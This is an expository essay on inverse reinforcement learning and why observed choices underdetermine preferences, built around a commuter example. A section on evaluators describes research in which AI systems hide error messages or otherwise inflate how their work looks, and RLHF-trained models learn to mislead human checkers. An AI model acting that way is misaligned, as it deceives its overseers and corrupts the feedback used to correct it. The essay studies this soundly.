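*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the recipe works for any policy that gives every action some chance. It would produce a perfectly fitting reward function even for someone who acted out of habit or chose by flipping a coin. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the reward function describes what anyone wants, or that the behavioural model is right.

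### A new timetable

The two versions of Ann choose differently once the city gives the trams their own lane and takes a lane away from the buses. The tram is then on time on 90 per cent of mornings and the bus on 70 per cent.

| What Ann wants | Bus rides, old timetable | Bus rides, new timetable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good terms with her boss (10 a day), by either vehicle | 86% | 14% |
| A ride on the bus (1.8 a ride), whatever her boss thinks | 86% | 86% |

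If Ann cares about her boss but her assistant has concluded that she likes buses, it will keep booking the bus, and no amount of data from the old timetable would have prevented this mistake. She will then be in trouble on 30 per cent of days instead of 10 per cent, and so loses an average of 2 units a day.

The mistake arises because the flat rewards are averages based on the old timetable's punctuality. A reward function that gave Ann 9 for each punctual trip would still have produced the right policy under the new timetable, because potential shaping preserves the best policy whatever the transition probabilities are.

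An assistant can also cause this problem itself, even if the city changes nothing. If it wakes Ann ten minutes earlier, both vehicles will get her to work on time more often, so the assistant has changed the transition probabilities that held while it was learning.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the new transition probabilities differ at all from the old ones, then under each of the three behavioural models a reward function can fit the behaviour and still have the wrong optimal policies. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. If the distance is small, optimising one function loses little as measured by the other. Under the new transition probabilities, some pairs of fitting reward functions are always at the maximum distance of 1.

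A small change in how often the bus is on time can reverse which option a reward function favours. Suppose the function adds 100 for every punctual bus trip and subtracts 900 for every late one. If the bus is on time 90 per cent of the time, these average out to zero. At 89 per cent they average −10, which outweighs the 1.8 by which Ann really prefers the bus.

Changing the discount factor causes similar trouble. Shaping can add 90 to the reward for one step and subtract 100 from the next, and with β = 0.9 the two changes cancel. If a machine plans for Ann with β = 0.95, they add up to a loss of 5.

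These are worst cases, and an observer who finds huge offsetting rewards implausible has less reason to worry about small changes. Skalse and Abate suggest limiting the analysis to a set of likely reward functions. The problem with Ann's boss is more ordinary, because neither reward function in the table is strange and commuters' timetables sometimes change.

### Ways to narrow the possibilities

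Let d be how much more Ann enjoys a bus ride than a tram ride, and x how much more a day on good terms is worth to her than a day in trouble. Because she takes the bus equally often in both states, her behaviour under the old timetable gives one equation:

d + 0.18x = 1.8

If Ann cares about her boss, d = 0 and x = 10, and if she likes buses, d = 1.8 and x = 0. Every combination between these two also fits. Each remedy in the literature adds a second equation, and the source of that equation is what matters.

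Economists traditionally get the missing numbers from an anchor action, whose reward the modeller takes as known in every state. The anchor is usually doing nothing or leaving, and its reward is usually set to zero. One example is the assumption, in the study of serialised fiction, that quitting a story is worth exactly zero. Knowing one reward per state supplies all n missing numbers. If the observer sets the tram's reward to 0 in both states, then x must be 0, and the observer concludes that Ann likes buses. But if she cares about her boss, a tram ride on good terms has a reward of 10, so the anchor is false and the assistant makes the same mistake as before. The old data can't reveal the error, because the model fits them perfectly either way.

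Anchors also work badly when people rarely take the anchor action, since the estimates then depend on very few observations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* allows other constraints, such as a known average reward across actions in each state, or separate records of outcomes, such as how patients fared under standard care. These records are evidence about the missing numbers, whereas setting a reward to zero is often only a convention. In a test with 20 actions, a method that added an independent sample of outcomes recovered the reward better than anchor methods that used behaviour alone.

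Another restriction lets rewards depend only on the state. Ann then can't enjoy the bus for its own sake, so d = 0 and x = 10. Cao and colleagues work out exactly when this restriction determines the reward function up to a constant. One advantage is that data can sometimes refute it. If Ann took the bus more often when on good terms than when in trouble, no reward function of this kind would fit, because her choice of vehicle has the same consequences in both states. But data that fit the restriction don't confirm it, since they also fit the bus lover.

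#### Watching the person somewhere else

It is safer to get the second equation from Ann herself. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to fix the reward function up to a constant, if the reward function stays the same and the environments differ sufficiently. Under the new timetable, Ann's behaviour gives

d − 0.18x = the new log odds of taking the bus

If she now takes the bus half the time, the log odds are 0, so d = 0.9 and x = 5. She likes the bus a little and also cares about her boss.

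Somebody has to find or create a second environment that differs enough from the first. If the new timetable had only narrowed the gap in punctuality from 20 percentage points to 19, the second equation would have been almost the same as the first. An error of 0.01 in the new log odds would then shift the estimate of x by about 1.1, compared with 0.03 under the reversed timetable. Estimating the log odds to within about 0.01 would take some 80,000 mornings. Ann must also have noticed the new timetable, and her tastes must have stayed the same.

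#### Different planning horizons

Observing people who weigh the future differently can serve the same purpose as observing behaviour in different environments. Suppose a colleague has Ann's tastes and commute but gives tomorrow a quarter of the weight of today. The colleague's log odds are d + 0.05x, which again gives a second equation. Cao and colleagues tried this on a simulated problem with ten states, five actions and randomly generated rewards. From one policy, with a discount factor of 0.95, their algorithm found reward functions that reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, the algorithm consistently recovered the true rewards up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

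By construction, both policies in the simulation came from the same reward function and both discount factors were correct. An observer of two real people has to assume both things.

An observer doesn't need a matching colleague if the person being observed has a deadline. Suppose Ann is leaving her job on Friday, so being on good terms with her boss on Saturday has no value to her. If she likes buses, she still takes the bus on her last morning with probability 0.86. If she cares about her boss instead, she no longer has a reason to prefer either vehicle. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour observed until a known end point can determine the reward function up to a constant, provided the rewards don't change over time, the observer knows what the final state is worth, and the person's actions lead to sufficiently varied paths through the states. But Ann has only one last morning in this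 job, and one ride reveals very little, so the observer would need many similar departures.

#### Preferring simple rewards

The remaining option is to choose among the fitting reward functions by their form. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider people whose rewards may change over time. One of their methods picks the fitting reward function that changes least often. It works backwards from the end of the record, extending each period of constant rewards for as long as some constant reward function fits, and then starts a new period. They prove that this minimises the number of changes. Another method looks for rewards built from as few features as possible.

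This doesn't settle Ann's case, because "she likes buses" and "she wants to be on good terms with her boss" tie at one feature each. If she actually likes the bus a little and also cares about her boss, the correct explanation needs two features, and a method that minimises their number will reject it. Shehab and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no general agreement on how to choose within the set. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects a reward function by least squares and proves how quickly estimates of it improve with more data, but that function may not be Ann's.

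### Predictions that survive

A machine doesn't always need the second equation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that all reward functions that fit the behaviour give the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay fixed. Under the old timetable, for example, always taking the bus beats always taking the tram by a discounted total of 18, whether Ann likes buses or cares about her boss. If she likes buses, the bus policy gains 1.8 a day from today, and if she cares about her boss, it gains an average of 2 a day from tomorrow. The logarithm of her choice probabilities also gives 18, so an assistant that only has to choose between these policies can rely on that alone.

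The data can also settle some predictions about changed conditions. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, give a general method for determining which ones, covering changes to people's rewards and to the options open to them. They apply it to firms entering and leaving a market and to farmers' use of land, and find in each case that the data settle only some of the predictions.

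Ann's commute has examples of both. If the city makes every bus ride better by exactly 1 unit, her log odds of taking the bus rise from 1.8 to 2.8 under either reward function, because shaping the rewards and then adding 1 gives the same result as adding 1 and then shaping. If the city makes every bus ride 10 per cent better, the observer needs to know what a ride was originally worth, and the two reward functions give different values for that. If the city closes the bus line, Ann can still choose between the tram and a hire bicycle, if there is one. If she chooses noisily, how often she already takes the tram relative to the bicycle predicts how she would choose between them, as long as the displaced bus passengers don't slow the trams down.

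Knowing which predictions the choice data can support does not tell us how accurate those predictions are. Flexible machine-learning methods for inferring rewards lack reliable margins of error, while classical economic methods obtain them by assuming a restrictive formula for the reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) develops a statistical framework meant to combine flexible estimation with reliable margins of error.

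Data that don't determine a prediction may still limit it to a range. *Choosing What to Calibrate and What to Estimate in Structural Models* (2026) cites new work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues that characterises such ranges. It then examines which quantities a modeller should fix by assumption so that errors in them affect the prediction least. If Ann's observer assumes only that she doesn't dislike the bus and doesn't enjoy being in trouble, so that neither d nor x is negative, her share of bus rides under the reversed timetable could be anything from 14 to 86 per cent. With a range that wide, her assistant would do better to ask her than to book.

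## Separating preferences from beliefs and from the options a person considered

The results so far take Ann's beliefs about buses and trams as known. If the observer doesn't know them, her choices are evidence only about the combination of her beliefs and preferences. Clarke (2016), in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, quotes Daniel Hausman's objection that economists can infer preferences from choices "only given premises concerning the agent's beliefs". Alexander Rosenberg made the converse point that nobody can infer beliefs from behaviour without assumptions about preferences.

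Clarke nevertheless defends economists who treat talk of preferences as shorthand for patterns of choice. On this account, accepting that Eve prefers lobster to steak only means believing something about what she would order. But the definition covers choices between guaranteed outcomes, where beliefs make no difference, and Clarke leaves Hausman's argument aside. The shorthand may be enough to predict demand for lobster. An assistant that knows the trams are running has the harder task of working out what Ann would choose if she knew it too.

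### Measuring beliefs and preferences together

Frank Ramsey sketched a way to separate preferences from beliefs in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". Bradley, in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, reads it as a solution to the problem of measuring partial belief, or belief that comes in degrees. Ramsey's method starts from an event that the person considers exactly as likely to happen as not and doesn't care about in itself. A coin toss works for Ann if, for any two prizes, she doesn't mind which one she gets for heads and which for tails.

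The coin gives a scale for her preferences. Let a quiet tram ride be worth 10 and a late arrival 0. If Ann is indifferent between a long walk to work and a coin toss between the quiet ride and the late arrival, the walk is worth 5. The scale then measures her other beliefs. Suppose she is also indifferent between the long walk and setting out for the tram, which gives her a quiet ride if the trams are running and makes her late if they are on strike. In that case

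P(trams running) = (5 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 0.5

Leonard Savage published the first rigorous derivation of probabilities and utilities together in 1954, according to Bradley's introduction to the field, *Decision Theory*. Savage describes a choice in terms of states of the world, outcomes and acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every state. Setting out for the tram is an act that assigns a quiet ride to "trams running" and a late arrival to "strike". The theorem starts from Ann's preferences among all possible acts. If they satisfy Savage's axioms, there is a probability P for each state and a utility u for each outcome such that she weakly prefers act f to act g exactly when

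Σ P(s) u(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s) u(g(s))

One axiom requires a person's ranking of acts to be complete and free of cycles. Another, the sure-thing principle, requires her to ignore any state in which the two acts she is comparing have the same outcome. Theorists usually state the result as follows: the probability P is unique, and the utility function u is unique apart from its zero point and unit.

Savage's theory requires a very rich set of acts. Thoma, in a survey also called *Decision Theory*, considers the most controversial assumption to be that every outcome has a constant act, which produces that outcome in every state. One such act would make a person very happy even if the apocalypse came tomorrow. Ann would need an opinion about an act that gives her a quiet tram ride even during a tram strike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Gaifman and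 Liu obtained essentially Savage's result in 2018 with only two constant acts.

The theory also requires that acts have no effect on which state occurs, and that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Bradley doubts that the second assumption holds even for paying a bus fare, because the fare is trivial in most months but may be unaffordable after a medical emergency or an unexpected credit card bill.

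Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that Ann's preferences fit the formula. Other formulas may fit them too, and one might describe her thinking better. The encyclopedia's notes suggest that inference to the best explanation still favours reading P and u as her actual beliefs and desires. That argument is weaker if two sets of beliefs and desires fit the same formula equally well.

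### Same choices, different beliefs

Suppose the bus is crowded but punctual whether or not the trams are on strike. Ann takes the bus, and two observers explain why.

| | Trams on strike | Trams running | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **First account: probability** | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Bus | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Tram | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| **Second account: probability** | 0.25 | 0.75 | |
| Bus | 12 | 4 | 6 |
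| Tram | 0 | 6.67 | 5 |

The second observer halves the probability of a strike and doubles the strike-day utilities. For other days, this observer raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.75 and multiplies the utilities by 2/3 to compensate. The same outcome then matters three times as much during a strike as on other days. That could well be true, for instance if a strike keeps half of Ann's colleagues at home and her boss badly needs her at work.

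The two accounts agree about every act Ann could choose, because expected utility depends only on the product of a state's probability and an outcome's utility in that state. For any other probabilities q(s), as long as none is zero,

p(s) u(o) = q(s) × [p(s) / q(s)] u(o)

So an observer can attribute to Ann any degree of belief in a strike short of certainty and adjust the utilities they attribute to her to match, which is known as the problem of state-dependent utility.

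The difference matters when somebody knows more than Ann does. If her assistant knows that the chance of a strike is 30 per cent, it can combine that figure with her utilities. On the first account, the tram is worth 7 and the bus 6, so the assistant should book the tram. On the second, the tram is worth 4.67 and the bus 6.4, so it should book the bus.

Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives an example in which a crown is worth one dollar if some event happens and two dollars if it doesn't. One observer watches someone bet small sums in dollars, finds that they don't mind whether a prize comes if the event happens or if it doesn't, and concludes that they think the event 50 per cent likely. Another observer watches the same person bet in crowns. Because a crown is worth twice as much if the event doesn't happen, the person demands two crowns if it happens for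 each crown if it doesn't, and this observer concludes that they think the event only one-third likely. Each observer has assumed that their own currency is worth the same whether or not the event happens.

### Constancy, caution and asking

The standard reply, which Ramsey and Savage each adopt in their own way, is to assume constancy, meaning that a prize is worth the same whichever event occurs. Baccelli objects that no choice could support this assumption, since the rival account also satisfies all of Savage's axioms. The indifference that defines Ramsey's coin also fits an account on which heads is one-third likely and prizes are worth twice as much after heads. Describing outcomes in more detail, so that "on time when the boss is short-handed" differs from "on time on an ordinary day", might restore constancy, but it makes Savage's constant acts impossible. A constant act has the same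 outcome in every state, so one of them would have to leave the boss short-handed on a day when everybody came in.

Choices can reveal more about a person who doesn't maximise expected utility. Suppose Ann thinks the chance of a strike could be anything from 40 to 60 per cent, and judges each act by whichever figure makes it look worst. She uses 60 per cent for acts that go badly in a strike and 40 per cent for acts that go well in one. A rival account has to multiply her strike-day utilities by some number a and her other utilities by some number b, and divide the probabilities by the same numbers. The new probabilities must still add up to 1 for both kinds of act:

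0.6/a + 0.4/b = 1

0.4/a + 0.6/b = 1

The only solution is a = b = 1, so no rival account of this kind exists. The same algebra applies to someone who can influence the event, such as a union official who can make a strike more or less likely. Baccelli's result shows that caution can also reveal a person's beliefs. Earlier theorists had thought that only such influence could.

The result still assumes that a strike changes the utility of outcomes by the same factor whichever act Ann chose. The range from 40 to 60 per cent may reflect her dislike of uncertainty as well as her beliefs. Baccelli finds that choices don't identify beliefs at all for someone who does maximise expected utility, which many theorists regard as the rational way to choose.

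The observer could also collect direct evidence of what Ann believes. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory avoids Savage's constant acts but doesn't yield unique probabilities. Thoma describes James Joyce's repair, which adds a second relation, "more likely than", with its own axioms. The probabilities become unique when this evidence about belief is combined with preferences. An assistant could ask Ann how likely she thinks a strike is.

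Paying her for accuracy can make her answer worse. Suppose the second account is true, so that she thinks a strike is 25 per cent likely and everything, including money, matters three times as much to her on strike days. The assistant asks for a probability r and fines her in proportion to (1 − r)² if there is a strike and r² if there isn't. Her expected loss is then proportional to

0.25 × 3 × (1 − r)² + 0.75 × r²

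which is smallest at r = 0.5. The fine would be an incentive for honesty if money had a constant value, but here it gives her a reason to report twice the probability she believes. An unpaid answer avoids this problem, although it depends on her willingness to think about the question and answer honestly.

### When one side is known

Econometricians usually assume that people's beliefs are accurate, which they call rational expectations. They estimate from records how often each event follows each action, and use those frequencies as the person's beliefs. This leaves only preferences to infer. The assumption is reasonable for the maintenance chief in Rust's study of bus engines, who had years of experience with them, but less so for someone who has misheard the news.

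Suppose the trams are on strike on 10 per cent of days, but Ann believes the figure is 50 per cent. Using the true figure, the observer calculates that the tram is worth 0.9 × 10, or 9, and concludes from her bus rides that a crowded bus is worth at least 9 to her, when its real value is 6. An assistant that relies on this estimate will keep booking the bus, although Ann would be better off by an average of 3 a day on the tram. To check the estimate, the assistant could tell Ann the true frequency and see whether she switches.

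An observer who already knows what someone wants can instead check whether that person's choices serve it as well as they could. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (2025), Anderson and colleagues studied where professional players aim their serves, which can go to the receiver's left, right or body. A player who mixes directions in equilibrium should have the same chance of winning with every serve strategy, since otherwise the player could win more by using the better ones more often. The data contradicted this. The researchers also computed a best serving strategy for each player and found that most elite servers would have won significantly more often with it than with the mixture they used.

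If these players want only to win, either their beliefs about which serves work are wrong or they fail to act on them. With the softmax formula and a known λ, an observer could estimate those beliefs. Suppose λ is 20 per unit of winning probability and a player serves left rather than right 73 per cent of the time. The log odds are about 1, so the player believes that serving left raises the chance of winning by 1/20, or five percentage points. If the records show no difference, the belief is mistaken. This inference is convincing in a professional match, where winning is plausibly almost all that matters. But a player who avoids one serve because of a sore shoulder would appear to have a false belief about how well that serve works.

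Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what remains unknown when an observer sees both an AI system's decisions and the quantity it maximises. They assume the system is "grounded", meaning it correctly predicts the effects of each of its decisions in the environment where the observer watches it. This assumption is plausible for a system trained in that environment by reinforcement learning. Even so, the system's behaviour there may not determine what it will do in a new environment.

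Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the data, 40 per cent of patients have a certain blood pressure reading. These patients do better on B and contribute 0.2 to its average advantage over A. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone this reading. The data don't show how the other 60 per cent would respond to either treatment with the new reading. In the AI's internal model, all of them might do well only on A, which would lower B's advantage by 0.6, or all might do well only on B, which would raise it by 0.6. The advantage the AI attributes to B could therefore be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer can't predict which treatment it will choose.

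Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out at least one decision under such an intervention. Ruling one out is generally easier if the new condition was already common in the data. In the medical example, if 90 per cent of patients had the reading and still contributed 0.2 to B's advantage, the unknown 10 per cent could change that advantage by at most 0.1 either way, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose B. They also prove that nobody can infer from behaviour alone whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair or harmful. Inferring what Ann wants is harder, because the observer doesn't know her reward function and she may not be grounded.

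### The options a person had in mind

A guest politely passes up the last apple in a bowl, but would have taken one if there had been two. Like the guest who left when offered tea or cocaine, this one breaks the weak axiom for a sensible reason. Amartya Sen used the example to attack such tests of consistency. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he argues that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

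One answer is to treat "taking an apple" and "taking the last apple" as different outcomes. The guest then prefers an ordinary apple to no apple, and no apple to the last one. These preferences are consistent, but Thoma explains that this strategy can remove any inconsistency, so the axioms then rule out nothing. For example, someone who prefers b to a, c to b and a to c has cyclic preferences, but the cycle disappears if "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c" count as different outcomes.

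Philosophers have proposed several limits on such redescriptions. Philip Pettit distinguishes two outcomes only if they differ in some quality the person cares about. John Broome does so only if someone could rationally prefer one to the other. Both rules make the observer's task circular, because the observer must know something about what the guest cares about, or could reasonably care about, before using the guest's choices to find out.

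*Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) adds two reasons why choosing can affect what is chosen. People may care about the process, including who does the choosing. Ann might be happy on a bus she picked but annoyed on the same bus if her assistant picked it. People may also have to choose before they have made up their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some gaps in a person's preferences would disappear after more thought, while others might never disappear. Ann has to get to work in either case, so an observer who infers a settled preference from her choice may be wrong.

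An observer also has to guess which options a person considered. Travel analysts don't see which routes a traveller thought about, and Tran and colleagues warn that a computer-generated list of candidate routes can bias the inference unless the analyst corrects for how the computer produced it. Newer models avoid such lists by giving some probability to every feasible route, but this means they assume Ann considered a tram even if she has never noticed its stop.

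Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan studied this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020). They classified mistakes by how the robot's assumed set of options overlaps with the person's real one, and by which of the sets contains the best option. In grid worlds, they simulated a noisily rational person choosing from one set and a robot interpreting the choice as if it came from another. They measured how this changed the robot's uncertainty and how much value it lost by acting on what it had inferred. Some kinds of mistake made no difference on average, while others did serious harm and could lead the robot to believe the opposite of the truth.

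The tram example shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose Ann knows only about the bus and the hire bicycle. Her assistant thinks it equally likely that she cares about speed or about cost, and assumes λ = 1.

| If Ann cares about | Tram | Bus | Bicycle | Chance of bus, from bus and bicycle | Chance of bus, from all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | 4 | 2 | 0 | 88% | 12% |
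| Cost | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 42% |

If the assistant knows Ann's real options, five bus rides make it 94 per cent sure that she cares about speed. If it assumes that she considered the tram, the same five rides make it more than 99 per cent sure that she cares about cost, since someone in a hurry would surely have taken the tram. More bus rides would only make it surer, so asking Ann whether she knows about the tram stop would help more than another month of data.

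### What an evaluator can see

Ann also can't react to something her assistant has hidden from her. People who rate the work of AI systems face the same problem. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), by Leon Lang and colleagues, models evaluators who see only part of what an AI did. The evaluators form beliefs about the rest and rate the work by its expected value given those beliefs. Training on their ratings then rewards the AI for looking good to them.

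Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training an AI on feedback from people who see only part of what it does leads to one or both of two failures. In deceptive inflation, the AI makes its work look better than it is. In overjustification, it does worse at the task in order to impress the evaluator. In one of their examples, an AI that installs software can hide the error messages.

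A numerical example shows both. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 and a failed one 0. The evaluator sees only the log and assumes that a log without errors means success 90 per cent of the time, so it gives such a log an expected score of 9. A failed installation with a visible error scores 0, but the AI can raise that to 9 by suppressing the message. After a success, the AI can also print a long report that proves the installation worked. This wastes time worth 0.5, which reduces the real value from 10 to 9.5 but raises the score from 9 to 9.5.

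If the developers know exactly what the evaluator saw and believed, they can correct for it. They would treat a score of 9 as an average over what the evaluator thought might have happened, rather than as the value of the installation. Lang and colleagues show that such feedback sometimes determines the value of every course of events up to a constant. In other realistic cases, ambiguity remains even with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs. For example, if the evaluator never sees anything that distinguishes two outcomes, the developers can learn only the value of some mixture of them from the ratings.

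Later in 2024, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, reported a related effect in people who checked a language model's answers under time pressure. Training on human feedback made the model better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. Their rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming problems. They could see everything the model had written but didn't have time to check it thoroughly.

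As a remedy, Lang and Patrick Forré proposed modelling what evaluators believe about an AI's behaviour and using that model to interpret their feedback, in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025). Because nobody can specify those beliefs precisely, they consider using a family of models, perhaps built from the internal representations of a large AI model, that is broad enough to include the right one. The proposal is preliminary, and it requires the developers to show that the family covers the evaluators' beliefs.

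### Values that refer to a person's own picture of the world

In the software example, an evaluator who saw everything would know whether the installation had worked. Some things people care about are harder to identify, even with a complete view. John Wentworth called this the pointers problem in a 2020 essay of that name. He argued that what people value is a function of variables in their own models of the world, including ones they never observe directly.

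"Good terms with my boss" is a variable in Ann's model. She estimates it from greetings, emails and the tone of meetings. If an assistant fits a reward function only to what she observes, it may conclude that she wants friendly emails and hide the curt ones. This would improve her estimate of the relationship without changing the relationship. Wentworth gives another example, in which an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. If the person ranks a world low because its pictures show evidence of genocide, the AI may learn only that the person prefers genocides to be hidden.

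To avoid this, the assistant has to find what in its own model corresponds to "good terms" in Ann's. Its model may be more accurate than hers and divide the world up differently. Perhaps her boss enjoys her company but doesn't trust her work. Ann has never separated being liked from being trusted, because until now they have always come together. If the assistant can improve one at the expense of the other, neither her past choices nor her current beliefs determine which it should pick. And if the boss resigned last week and an automatic mailer sends the greetings, nothing in the assistant's model corresponds to what Ann has been trying to protect.

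## Modelling human mistakes, and the cost of modelling them wrongly

More information would correct Ann's false belief about the tram strike, but it wouldn't help with her alarm clock. In the evening she sets it for half past six because she wants an unhurried breakfast. In the morning she knows what time it is and that getting up late means rushing breakfast, but nine times out of ten she presses the snooze button anyway.

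A model that treats mistakes as random noise gets Ann's preference backwards, because temptation can make someone act against a preference most of the time and random noise can't. With two options, Boltzmann rationality gives the better one a probability of at least one half, whatever the value of λ. An observer who uses this model and sees Ann get up on one morning in ten therefore has to conclude that she would rather sleep. With λ = 1, the observer estimates that the extra sleep is worth 2.2 units more to her than the breakfast. A lower λ makes the estimated gap larger, and seeing more mornings in the same proportion makes the observer more certain.

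Setting the alarm is some evidence that Ann wants to get up, though she may prefer to sleep and set it out of guilt. To use that evidence, an observer needs a model in which her evening and morning choices can conflict.

### Inferring the mistake along with the preference

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a smoker who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict the smoking very well and still be wrong about what the smoker values. To address this, they build two kinds of mistake, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, into the model of how people plan, and then infer the mistakes and the preferences together.

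Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward that is d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. If k = 1 and each step is a day, a person prefers 100 dollars now to 110 dollars tomorrow, because tomorrow's money counts for only 55. But 110 dollars in 31 days counts for 3.44 and 100 dollars in 30 days for 3.23, so from a month away the same person would rather wait the extra day, then change their mind when the thirtieth day comes. Someone who discounts exponentially, by a fixed factor β per step, never reverses a choice in this way.

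A hyperbolic discounter can plan in two ways. A naive planner expects to go on weighing the options as they look today. A sophisticated planner correctly predicts the later change of mind. In both cases the value of action a in state s, seen from d steps away, is

U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + expected value of the next action a′, seen from d + 1 steps away

and the two differ only in which a′ the person expects to take. The naive planner predicts a′ using the discounts for a delay of d + 1, and the sophisticated planner predicts it using a delay of zero, which is how the choice will look when it arrives. Both then choose by the softmax formula.

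The observer doesn't know the utilities, the beliefs, k, λ or the type of planner. Evans and colleagues gave each a uniform prior over a limited range, computed how probable the observed steps were under each combination, and applied Bayes' rule.

Their test problem is a small street grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. One agent takes the shortest path towards the café, comes to the more distant doughnut branch and goes in. No unbiased planner would do this, because it would have continued to the café if it wanted to eat there and gone to the nearer branch if it wanted a doughnut.

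A made-up example shows what an observer can learn from this lapse. The nearer branch is three steps from the start, the farther branch four and the café six, with k = 1 and no noise. The café has value C and a doughnut has value D. The agent sets off for the café only if C/7 is more than D/4. At the door of the farther branch, the café is still two steps away, so they go in only if D is more than C/3. Although the agent ate a doughnut, the observer can infer that they value the café between 1.75 and 3 times as much.

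A sophisticated agent with the same tastes takes a longer route to avoid the doughnuts. But if the noodle shop on that route is closed, the agent may instead have gone that way because it wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

### What human judges made of the same walks

Evans and colleagues then showed these walks to people, assuming that people are good at inferring each other's preferences in everyday settings. In one experiment, 120 people who had already seen the agent go to the café twice rated several explanations for the lapse and the detour. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the lapse and avoiding temptation highest for the detour. In another, 71 people saw a single walk without any history and wrote their own explanations. They gave false beliefs and plain preferences (for instance, a liking for the farther branch) as explanations more often than temptation.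 The model had the same top three explanations as these people. Temptation also ranked low in the model, because it explains the walk only if the utilities fall in a narrow range, like the one between 1.75 and 3 above.

In the last experiment, the hardest test of the idea, the agent eats doughnuts in two of three episodes and reaches the café once, by the detour. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. The model of Evans and colleagues gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, and 54 per cent of 50 human subjects said that it does.

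That agreement is weaker than it looks, because 54 per cent of the 50 people is only 27, and the reported margin of seven points includes an even split. The two figures also measure different things, since 0.59 is one model's confidence and 54 per cent is a share of people, each of whom may have been quite sure. The experiment does show that people don't just equate what someone chooses most often with what that person wants most. If they did, nearly everyone would have said doughnuts. It can't show whether the people were right, because an agent in a diagram has no preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgment as a priority.

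### Predicting a bias and correcting it

An assistant that knows Ann's bias exactly may still not know what to do about it. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym. Joining costs 1, the workout costs 16 and the benefit afterwards is worth 30, with one step between each, and the person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. On the day of joining, the whole plan is worth

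−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so joining looks worthwhile. At the gym door, the workout and its benefit are worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. A naive person joins and goes home. A sophisticated one sees this coming and never joins. Skalse and Abate also describe a resolute person, who sticks to the original plan and works out.

Suppose Ann is naive and has these rewards. Her colleague Ben is also naive, but he gets 1 unit of pleasure from joining, loses 1 from a workout and gets no benefit from it afterwards. For both of them, joining looks worth 1 and the workout looks worth −1 when the time comes. They therefore behave identically, and if they choose noisily, they make each choice as often as each other. But without the discounting, Ann would gain 13 by joining and working out, while Ben would do best to join and stay at home. An assistant that knows everything about their bias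 can't tell which of them to encourage to work out, however long it watches them at this one gym.

Skalse and Abate prove that the problem is general. In nearly all environments that always end after a limited number of steps, the behaviour of naive, sophisticated or resolute people leaves the reward function too ambiguous to determine the best policy under exponential discounting. The exception is when that discounting weights the next step against the present one as the person does. A model of Ann's bias is enough to predict what she will do, but helping her overcome it also requires evidence from elsewhere, such as a gym with different prices.

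### Mistakes that reveal more than good choices

Biases can also help the observer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated a range of biases by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time.

| Bias | Change to the calculation |
| --- | --- |
| Random mistakes | A softmax average replaces the value of the best action |
| Illusion of control | The person raises every probability to a power n and rescales, so a large n makes likely outcomes look certain |
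| Optimism or pessimism | Good outcomes, or bad ones, get extra probability |
| Loss aversion | Large rewards count for less than their full size, and losses get an extra weight |
| Neglect of duration | The most intense moment counts, instead of the sum of all moments |
| Short-sightedness | The discount factor is too low, or the person plans only a few steps ahead |

The experiments used simulated people because a real person's true reward function is unknown, which leaves nothing to check the observer's answer against. The main test used 20 random decision problems, with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate reward functions. The observer was given the simulated person's bias and up to 30 steps of behaviour. It computed exact probabilities for the candidates, and its score was the probability it gave to the true one.

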